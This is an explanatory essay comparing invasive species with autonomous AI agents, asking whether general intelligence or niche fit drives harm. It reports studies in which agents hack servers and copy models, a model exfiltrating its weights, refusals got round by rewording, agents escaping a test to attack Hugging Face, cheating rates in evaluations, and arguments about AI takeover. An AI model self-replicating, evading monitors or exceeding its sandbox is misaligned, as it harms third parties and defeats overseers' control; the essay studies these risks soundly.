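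This kind of mismatch seems to matter in water too. *Distinctiveness magnifies the impact of biological invaders in aquatic ecosystems* (Ricciardi and Atkinson) compared harmful and less harmful invaders and found that the harmful ones more often belonged to a genus new to the lake or river. E, like niche fit, depends on both the invader and the place, so the same fish could do little harm in a river full of its relatives and great harm in one that has none.

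### The chytrid fungus

The amphibian chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, has probably harmed more species than any other known pathogen. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it and a related fungus to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, about 6.5% of those known. They presumed 90 of these extinct, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. *B. dendrobatidis* caused nearly all the damage.

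The exact count is disputed. Other biologists objected in 2020 that the evidence tying the fungus to many of the declines was inadequate, since few people were testing frogs for it during the worst declines, in the 1980s. Scheele and colleagues stood by their figure. Both sides accept that the fungus has devastated some species. Field researchers have watched it arrive at sites in Central America and seen frogs die in large numbers within months.

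The fungus kills frogs by damaging their skin, through which they take in water and salts. An infection that would be a nuisance to a mammal can therefore be fatal to a frog. In *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis* (2009), Voyles, Young and colleagues infected green tree frogs with the fungus. The sick frogs' skin moved less than half the normal amount of salts, potassium in their blood fell by about half, and their hearts eventually stopped.

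Although this disease kills its hosts readily, it often doesn't burn out before wiping out a vulnerable species, because other species carry it without becoming very ill. American bullfrogs, which people have farmed and traded around the world, can sustain the fungus in a pond where a more vulnerable frog is dying out. The spores can swim only short distances, so much of the fungus's range is due to the trade in live amphibians.

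Whether the fungus has a large effect per individual depends on whether we count spores or infected frogs. Pearson puts disease organisms among the invaders whose individual effects are small but whose numbers are enormous, and one spore does very little. Per infected frog, the effect is very large in a vulnerable species and close to zero in a bullfrog.

The fungus has no nervous system, so intelligence of its own played no part. Genetic evidence points to an origin in East Asia, where frogs carry the fungus without the mass deaths seen elsewhere. Its history resembles a fixed-system test, because much the same organism was catastrophic for hosts new to it but fairly harmless to those that had long lived with it. However, the strains differ, and nobody controlled the other conditions.

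### The brown tree snake

The brown tree snake did its damage on a single island, Guam. It is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands, and reached Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam covers about 540 square kilometres and had no native snake that climbed trees to eat birds.

When Guam's forest birds began to disappear, biologists first suspected pesticides or disease. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, showed that the birds had vanished from each part of the island at about the time the snake spread there. She also put live birds in traps as bait, and snakes took more of them where wild birds had declined than where wild birds were still common.

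In *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), Wiles, Bart and colleagues concluded that the snake had severely affected 17 of Guam's 18 native bird species. Among native and introduced birds together, 12 species had probably stopped breeding on the main island, and eight more had declined by at least 90% in all or part of it. At one forest site, declines of that size took an average of only 1.6 years. Birds did better if they nested or roosted where snakes had trouble reaching them. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct, while the Guam kingfisher survived because zoos took in and bred some of the last birds.

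Each snake was dangerous because it could climb to nests at night and eat eggs, chicks and adult birds that had no effective defence. The snakes were also abundant, with an estimated peak density on Guam of 50 to 100 per hectare. Lizards and rats, some of them also introduced, kept the snakes fed after birds became scarce. Without this other prey, the snakes would probably have starved before finding the last nests.

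Unlike the fungus, the snake has a brain, and some ability to learn may help it hunt. But brown tree snakes in Australia and New Guinea have similar brains and live among plenty of birds. Something about Guam, such as its unprepared birds, its abundant lizards or its lack of animals that eat snakes, must explain most of the difference in harm. This comparison cannot show which of these mattered most, because they all changed at once for the snake when it reached Guam.

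### Extinctions on islands and harm to widespread species

According to the IPBES *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (2023), invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of plants and animals and were the only cause of 16%. The report estimates that they cost the world economy more than $423 billion in 2019. About 90% of the extinctions caused mainly by invasive species happened on islands.

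Island species are often unprepared for new predators and diseases, and they tend to have small ranges. The flycatcher lived on only one island, so the snake could destroy the species by occupying that island. The snake also eliminated the Mariana fruit dove from Guam, but the species survived because it also lives on other islands. Scheele and colleagues likewise found that the fungus had hit amphibians with small ranges especially hard.

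A species with many separate populations is less likely to be driven extinct. Suppose an invader has a 90% chance of wiping out each population, and that the outcomes are independent. A species with one population has a 90% chance of extinction. With 20 populations the chance is about 12%, and with 100 it is less than one in 30,000. Humans live on every continent in very different conditions, so the record of island extinctions is weak evidence that a mindless invader could drive them extinct.

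In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus from Asia killed billions of American chestnut trees across most of the eastern United States. The species survives mainly as sprouts from old roots, which the fungus does not kill. The chestnut's wide range saved it from extinction but not from collapse, because nearly all the trees shared the same weakness and the calculation's assumption of independent populations did not hold.

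The passenger pigeon numbered in the billions and ranged over much of the same region, yet it was extinct by 1914. People wiped it out, and also cut down the forests it fed in. Hunters used the telegraph to learn where the birds were nesting and the railway to reach them, so the pigeons had few places left to hide as they became rare. In terms of feeding rates, the hunters behaved more like a Type II predator than a Type III one. Intelligence may matter most when the remaining targets are scattered and hard to find.

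Harm to people can also be great without causing extinction. An autonomous system that shut down hospitals or power supplies in one country could kill many people without threatening the species. The chestnut is a closer comparison for harm of that size than the flycatcher.

### Which terms intelligence would raise

The formula can describe autonomous systems if R is the number of organisations that run a system, A is the average number of copies in each, and E is the damage done by one copy. If 100 organisations each run ten copies, and every copy causes $1,000 of damage, the total damage is $1 million.

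General intelligence could raise all three terms. A more capable system might work in unfamiliar networks, which would raise R, and might keep more of its copies running by avoiding detection, which would raise A. It might also do more with whatever access it had. Because the terms multiply, a 50% rise in each would more than triple the total, to almost $3.4 million.

Any of these terms can rise, however, without the system becoming more intelligent. R grows when many organisations use the same vulnerable software, and A grows when people launch more copies. If someone gave every copy access to a payment account and the damage per copy rose tenfold, the total would reach $10 million with no change in the system's ability. For a single copy in one organisation, R and A are both one, so the impact equals E, which could be enormous if that copy controls a power grid.

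A generally intelligent system would probably differ most from the fungus and the snake in E. Each of those had only a narrow way of doing harm, which succeeded because the victims could not cope with it. A system that could plan might look for the most damaging action available and change its method when defenders blocked the first one, so its effect would depend less on a lucky match with one kind of victim.

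This argument applies to a system that is trying to cause harm or to reach a goal that requires it. When the damage is accidental, greater ability could lower E. An agent that understands its instructions better is less likely to delete a company's database by mistake. But the company may respond to the agent's good record by giving it access to more databases, so its worst mistakes would do more damage even though it makes fewer of them.

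## What drove success in experiments and incidents with AI agents

Some researchers now compare AI agents much as botanists compared plants in shared gardens, by putting different models into the same surroundings. The fullest test of whether agents can spread comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models could break into a computer and set up a working AI model there.

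### Copying a model to another computer

In each run, the researchers started an agent on one of two simulated computers with a single instruction to break into the other, copy a model's trained parameters and supporting software there, and start the copy. No person helped after that. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

The target was easy to attack. It had one simple security flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and enough computing power to run the copy. It also kept login details where a real website would rarely store them. The instruction named the target, so the agent did not have to find one. The experiment therefore tests what agents can do once they have reached a suitable target.

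The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models. The Qwen models are open-weight and come from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
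| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Comparing the generations of Claude, or of GPT, comes close to a fixed-environment test, because all six models had the same target and tools. Each copied Qwen3.5-122B instead of itself, because outsiders cannot download these models' parameters. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and GPT's from 0% to 33% in seven. The samples are small, but chance cannot explain Claude's rise, because the margins of error for Opus 4 (about 2% to 18%) and Opus 4.6 (about 65% to 90%) do not overlap.

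The records of each step show where the improvement happened.

| Runs that reached each step | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the model's parameters | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got answers from the copy | 2 | 6 | 29 |

All three generations broke in almost every time, so the target was too easy to show whether the later ones were better at breaking in. The improvement was in moving a very large model and getting it to run, which is ordinary work for a systems administrator. Opus 4.6 may have done this better because it was generally more capable, or because Anthropic had given it more practice at that kind of work. The results are consistent with both explanations.

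On long tasks, a modest improvement in the success rate at each step can also look like a large jump in ability. An agent that gets through each step of an eight-step task 70% of the time finishes the task about 6% of the time. At 97.4% per step, it finishes 81% of the time. Opus 4's failures were less evenly spread, since most of its runs ended at the copying step. Lacking one skill can keep an otherwise able model's success rate close to zero, and a better tool or a clearer instruction might fix that as effectively as a smarter model would. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open-weight models' late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory.

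Of the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, the older one produced no copies in 25 runs and the newer one produced four in 31. If both models were equally likely to succeed, all four successes would still come from the newer one about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of improvement between generations.

Comparisons between the open-weight models and the others are less reliable, because Air and colleagues gave the open-weight models different software for controlling a computer and had them hand the copying over to a second agent. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of attempts, but GPT-5.4 had to move a much larger model. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, and if refusals counted as failures, its success rate would be 15% and Qwen3.6-27B's would be 27%. The Qwen models also refused many attempts, but rewording the task could get round this,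 so refusals are a weak defence.

### Hardware as part of the niche

Qwen3.6-27B ran on one GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needed two GPUs, each more powerful, so fewer computers could host it. The smaller model also succeeded more often, in 33% of runs compared with 19%, but each model had fewer than 50 runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

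In a hypothetical group of 1,000 poorly defended servers, 200 could run the smaller model and 40 could run the larger one. If each model made one attempt on every server that could run it, the smaller would produce about 66 copies and the larger about eight. Most of that gap comes from hardware, because five times as many servers can run the smaller model. Its higher success rate multiplies the total by less than two.

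Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at the task, but it could not have copied itself without first stealing its own parameters from Anthropic. It left working copies of Qwen3.5-122B instead, so the next attack would depend on Qwen's abilities, and the expected success rate would fall from 81% to 19%. Air and colleagues add that the most capable models may need specialised equipment, which would limit where a stolen copy could run.

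The researchers also let copies of Qwen3.5-122B attack further targets, each with a different flaw, which roughly tests the same model in new surroundings. The agents gained full control of the first target in 64% of runs, the second in 94% and the third in 96%. But the share of runs that ended with a working copy fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%. The results do not isolate the effect of the targets, because the second and third attacks also started from computers that earlier agents had set up, sometimes in odd ways.

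If every copy made a single attempt, a chain of three successes at these rates would happen about once in a thousand tries. But copies could make many attempts, since each took 30 to 60 minutes and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that tried a new server every hour for ten days, with a 6% chance of success each time, would make about 14 more copies. The weakest assumption in this calculation is an endless supply of suitable servers. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with GPUs that are both reachable and vulnerable.

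General ability did help with part of that obstacle. In a separate demonstration on real rented machines, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw at each step. The Slammer worm could use only one flaw, so an agent that can work out how to exploit several has more potential hosts. But the models that provide this versatility are large. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much as Slammer, and each copy needs expensive hardware to run.

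None of the targets had defenders, so the experiments do not compare the same agent's success on a neglected network with its success on a well-protected one. That comparison would be the best evidence of how much the environment matters.

### Other tests of self-replication

Much older models do well when they don't have to break into the second computer. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Pan and others that gave an agent direct access to that computer. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier open-weight model, and copied itself in 70% of attempts, more than twice the rate of any Qwen model in the Palisade tests. The two experiments used different software, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much direct access helps.

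RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and others published in 2025, splits self-replication into smaller skills: obtaining resources, getting a model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent, a 6.7% chance of success on each one is enough for a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, so a model could pass most of the tests and still fail to combine the skills.

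The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been testing models on simplified versions of the task for longer. Air and colleagues report that success in its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

A model's tendency to try something is separate from its ability to do it, and depends heavily on circumstances. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of the comparison trials. The training presumably did little for the model's general ability, but it gave the model new claims about its situation.

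### Whether general scores predict dangerous skills

The most direct way to measure how closely dangerous skills follow general capability would be to give many models both a broad set of ordinary tests and a set of dangerous tasks, then check whether the scores rise together. The self-replication studies are less direct because they mostly arrange models by date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, plots self-replication scores against each model's release date, alongside scores for more basic skills and for simplified AI research.

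Release dates are a poor substitute for general scores, because newer models have more practice with code and better tools as well as more general capability. A strong correlation over several years can also hide large differences between models of the same age. For example, height and vocabulary rise together as children grow up, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among children in the same class.

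Anthropic and OpenAI released two leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in the same month. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.5 produced six working copies in 37 runs, while GPT-5.1 produced none in 85. If the two were equally good at the task, all six successes would go to Opus 4.5 by chance only about once in 1,700 times. The models evidently differed in something that mattered for this task, which could be a specific skill or how well each one worked with the software that Palisade had written for both.

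Air and colleagues cite work by the security company AISLE, which found that small open-weight models with carefully built software around them could match the leading models on some hacking tasks. A general score measures the model without that software, so it may understate what a modest model could do once someone has fitted it to one job.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a particular security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

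*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a large archive of messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a shared software store, and other agents found it. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

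Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the hidden codes, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check whether they had used the intended flaw, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

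According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What would have prevented it

The incident was not a planned experiment, so there is no comparison group. The best anyone can do is ask, for each apparent cause, whether the attack would have happened without it.

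Much weaker agents could not have carried out the attack, which required discovering flaws that nobody had reported. It is harder to say how much general capability the agents needed. About 95% of those involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as similar in scale. Agents on the experimental model were far more likely to take part if OpenAI launched equal numbers of each, but equally likely if 95% of all the agents it launched used that model. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators give the numbers launched.

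The experimental model also had the advantage of having practised in surroundings very like the ones it later exploited. OpenAI trained it while agents were already using the software store to trade messages and reach the internet. During a training run that contributed to the model, unauthorised communication and probing of OpenAI's systems became more common, and OpenAI says training reinforced some of the probing. This supports a niche-fit explanation, although a model with greater general intelligence might also have learned more from the same practice.

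Even if each agent had only a tiny chance of setting up a message board, running tens of thousands of them could make it almost certain that at least one would. Agents had a board in May, and in July two appeared within about six hours of each other, apparently independently.

Having many agents also helped once the board existed, because all of them could use what one discovered. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords and, a day later, a way to make the company's servers disclose data. Hundreds of agents then switched to attacking the servers, and another agent gained the ability to run code on them. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

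Few of the agents created others, however. OpenAI launched them, including further batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity on the board fell sharply when many of the runs ended. In ecological terms, the population was not established and depended on new arrivals. But the messages remained after the agents were gone, and later agents learned techniques from them.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group, so a task in the group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. Some of these tasks may have been possible but very hard, though Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

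Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. Training often rewards an agent for finishing a task and penalises it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the reward is R and the penalty is F. The agent finishes the task with probability h if it obeys the rules and b if it breaks them, and the monitor catches a violation with probability d. Breaking the rules then brings more reward, on average, when

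$$(b-h)R > dF$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and a penalty of 5 if it is caught breaking the rules. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the average penalty per violation is 0.25. On a solvable task, breaking the rules might raise the chance of finishing from 80% to 90%, and the average gain of 0.10 is too small to offset that penalty. The gain exceeds the penalty when a task is impossible within the rules and breaking them might raise the chance of finishing from zero to 40%. An agent trained under these conditions could learn to follow the rules on ordinary tasks and break them when it gets stuck.

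Baum's argument is about incentives and does not establish what happened in OpenAI's training. But similar behaviour has followed impossible tasks elsewhere. In May, OpenAI's agents began probing the software store after OpenAI gave them work that depended on files they could not reach. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security test that a mistake had made unsolvable. The model responded by running code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into AISI's own systems. It was apparently not part of a large group of agents.

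**Unintended openings.** The agents shared a software store with internet access. If OpenAI had given each agent a separate copy with no outside connection, the attack could hardly have started the way it did. Closing individual openings was less effective. On 5 and 6 July, after the store crashed, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages agents had left there. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

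This is the best evidence in the incident that ability can make up for a less open environment. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. But the July repair was a limited test of her claim, because it left the shared store and its internet connection in place. Agents got round a partial fix, which is little evidence of how they would have coped with full isolation.

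OpenAI's staff responded slowly and missed several chances to stop the agents. One team saw some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the later attack as unsafe.

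Removing any one of several causes would probably have prevented this particular attack. If the attack needed all of them, it makes no sense to ask what share of it each one produced. Some causes would have been easier to remove than others. OpenAI could have fully isolated the agents, removed the impossible tasks or run far fewer agents at once, and still learned a good deal about what the model could do. It could not have removed the model's capability, because it was trying to measure a highly capable model.

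The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the experimental model themselves, so they could not test it on solvable tasks or in a smaller group. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports similar incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted on the real internet during AISI's tests. AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and was unsure whether they understood that their actions had real effects. The environment may have contributed differently in these tests, by giving the agents too little information about where the test ended.

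### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Under the formula for rule-breaking, greater ability could make an agent more or less likely to break rules. A more capable agent can finish more tasks honestly, which raises h and leaves it less to gain from cheating. It may also be better at cheating and at avoiding detection, which raises b and lowers d. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, the monitor and the training.

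AISI measured how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was off limits. Every model sometimes tried it, and AISI found no clear trend with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the three GPT models are too close to rank. AISI concludes that training methods substantially affect this behaviour.

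These figures are minimum estimates, because AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and it may have missed some. If more capable models hide their cheating better, actual cheating could be rising even if detected cheating stays flat.

More recent results show much larger differences. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for other models.

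| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Several of the leading models are at the top of this table, where they cheated least, but they should be near the bottom if general capability drove cheating. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models scored below 20%, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, so being less capable than the leaders did not make them cheat less.

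The small differences in the table could be chance, because the margins of error are wide. The one for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are too big to be chance, but they don't show that capability reduces cheating. Developers that build the most capable models may also work hardest to train cheating out of them. Baum also raises the possibility that a model able to tell safety training from ordinary work could learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Such a model might also behave better in a safety test than it does for its users.

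A lower rate of cheating does not guarantee less harm. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would still cheat 8,000 times a day if people ran it a million times a day. The damage also varies from case to case. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, a minor loss that most companies could repair. AISI points out that more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, so harm could grow even if the rate stays the same.

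## The case that general intelligence matters most

The argument that general intelligence is the main danger concerns the gap between humans and a system that outthinks them at almost everything. Tests of AI agents compare models of fairly similar ability, so the argument rests mostly on history and reasoning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that humans owe their dominant position to their brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, opens with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power".

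*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently take control away from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, for a combined estimate of about 5%, and a year later he raised that estimate to more than 10%. The argument requires AI systems, though not necessarily superintelligent ones, that can make plans, understand what they would gain from having power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

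The argument that general intelligence matters more than niche fit depends on four claims. The first is that humans came to dominate other animals through general problem-solving. The second is that a system with more of this ability could find or make openings in almost any environment, and the third is that it could keep doing so as people closed them. The fourth is that it could overcome the many different obstacles to civilisation-scale harm, most of which would stop a system with only one talent.

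### How humans came to dominate other animals

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) explains human success with an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, and most organisms have defences. Plants evolve poisons and animals evolve speed or armour, and the species that eat them evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Humans can think of a way round within a lifetime and tell one another about it.

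Pinker gives the example of the Yanomamö people of the Amazon, who hunt armadillos by filling their burrows with smoke. On one hunt, the men dug several holes and missed the burrow each time. One of them then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the entrance and twirled it, so the others could hear where the knot was and dig there. Burrows protect armadillos from most predators, but armadillos could not evolve a defence against a trick that someone had invented that day.

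The extinction of most of the world's largest land animals may show what general intelligence can do. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more have survived. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors, but almost total in Australia, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but caused no similar losses. Elephants and their relatives lived in North America through 16 million years of changing climate and died out there only after people came.

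*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* adds evidence from the genomes of 139 living large species. Populations of 91% of them had declined, and the declines became universal between about 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than it fits changes in climate. This evidence is not fully independent, because some of the same researchers worked on both papers. The cause is still in dispute. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, cites two recent studies that used sophisticated models and reached opposite conclusions, one that humans were the cause and the other that the climate was.

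Even if humans were responsible, intelligence does not explain the whole pattern. Losses differed between Australia and Africa, although the people in both places had much the same brains. Australian animals had no experience of skilled hunters, and the African species that were easiest to hunt may have died out much earlier. The brown tree snake's effect on Guam also depended on unprepared prey. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and hunted very large animals, but did not cause extinctions on this scale. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans differed from them in population density and culture.

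Intelligence helps explain how humans could hunt such different prey in such different places. They hunted mammoths in Siberia and giant ground sloths in South America, and no fixed set of inherited hunting traits would have suited both.

### Intelligence and culture

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) agree that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees but deny that this is enough to explain our success. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult habitat. People rely on tools and techniques that built up over generations, often without understanding why they work.

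Their best-known example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. His men had a large library, three years' food and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Netsilik people had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is not entirely fair, because more than 100 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned their ships, and they needed far more food than Amundsen's crew of seven.

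Boyd and colleagues also describe the Polar Inuit of Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. For 40 years the survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them, and their population shrank. They adopted the tools again as soon as another group of Inuit brought them.

Cleverness can even lead people to make harmful mistakes. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make edible by soaking and toasting it at length. A clever cook might try a shorter method, taste nothing wrong and conclude that the extra work was unnecessary, but doses of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years.

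The cultural account weakens the comparison between a superintelligence and one brilliant person, but this may not be much comfort. AI models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start with a large share of human culture. Agents can also pass on discoveries much faster than people can, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. However, the books on Franklin's ships did not contain what the Netsilik knew, and a model's training data may likewise not contain what the engineers at a particular power station know. A system would have to learn such things on the spot or get someone to teach it.

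If culture explains much of human success, population size matters as well as intelligence. A large population can try more ideas and is less likely to forget the good ones. A million AI agents with ordinary ability might achieve more by sharing what they learned than one far more intelligent agent working alone.

### Extinctions without intelligence

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Its main example is the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. The plants changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, including many animals more intelligent than any plant. Another example, which the essay does not mention, is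 Guam, where a snake wiped out several species of birds that were probably at least as intelligent as it was.

Proponents usually reply that most species differ too little in intelligence for it to outweigh their other strengths and weaknesses, but humans are so far ahead that their intelligence does. A rhino could easily kill an unarmed person, but people with guns and vehicles have nearly wiped out several kinds of rhino, mainly because they wanted the horns or the land.

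Devonian plants show that destroying other species does not require intelligence. The case for worrying about superintelligence depends on a different claim, that a large enough advantage in intelligence is sufficient for gaining control, and the plants are not evidence against it.

The evidence that general intelligence is sufficient comes from just one species, however. Humans also have hands, language and accumulated culture, so their history can't show how large an advantage in intelligence has to be, or what intelligence would achieve without them. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also notes that an uneducated human alone would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

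*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, also cites invasive species, including rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam and rats on islands, as historical examples of takeovers. But it attributes their success to "a local advantage and fast reproduction", which is a fair description of niche fit. These invasions show that a small introduction can transform a region, but not that intelligence makes this possible. The essay's human examples have a similar weakness. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but there is no reason to think that Spaniards were more intelligent than Incas. The essay also acknowledges that he exploited a civil war and that disease had already weakened the population.

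### Finding and making openings

Biologists usually describe a niche by its conditions, such as temperature or the presence of competitors. Pinker uses the word more loosely, defining the cognitive niche as the opportunity that "any environment provides" to an organism that can understand how that environment works. *General intelligence*, a reference entry, gives the example of building. Bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct, but a person who has seen both can imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

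In 2026, AI models found software security flaws that nobody had reported, including some that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. An AI agent may therefore be able to break into a network that a worm such as Slammer could not.

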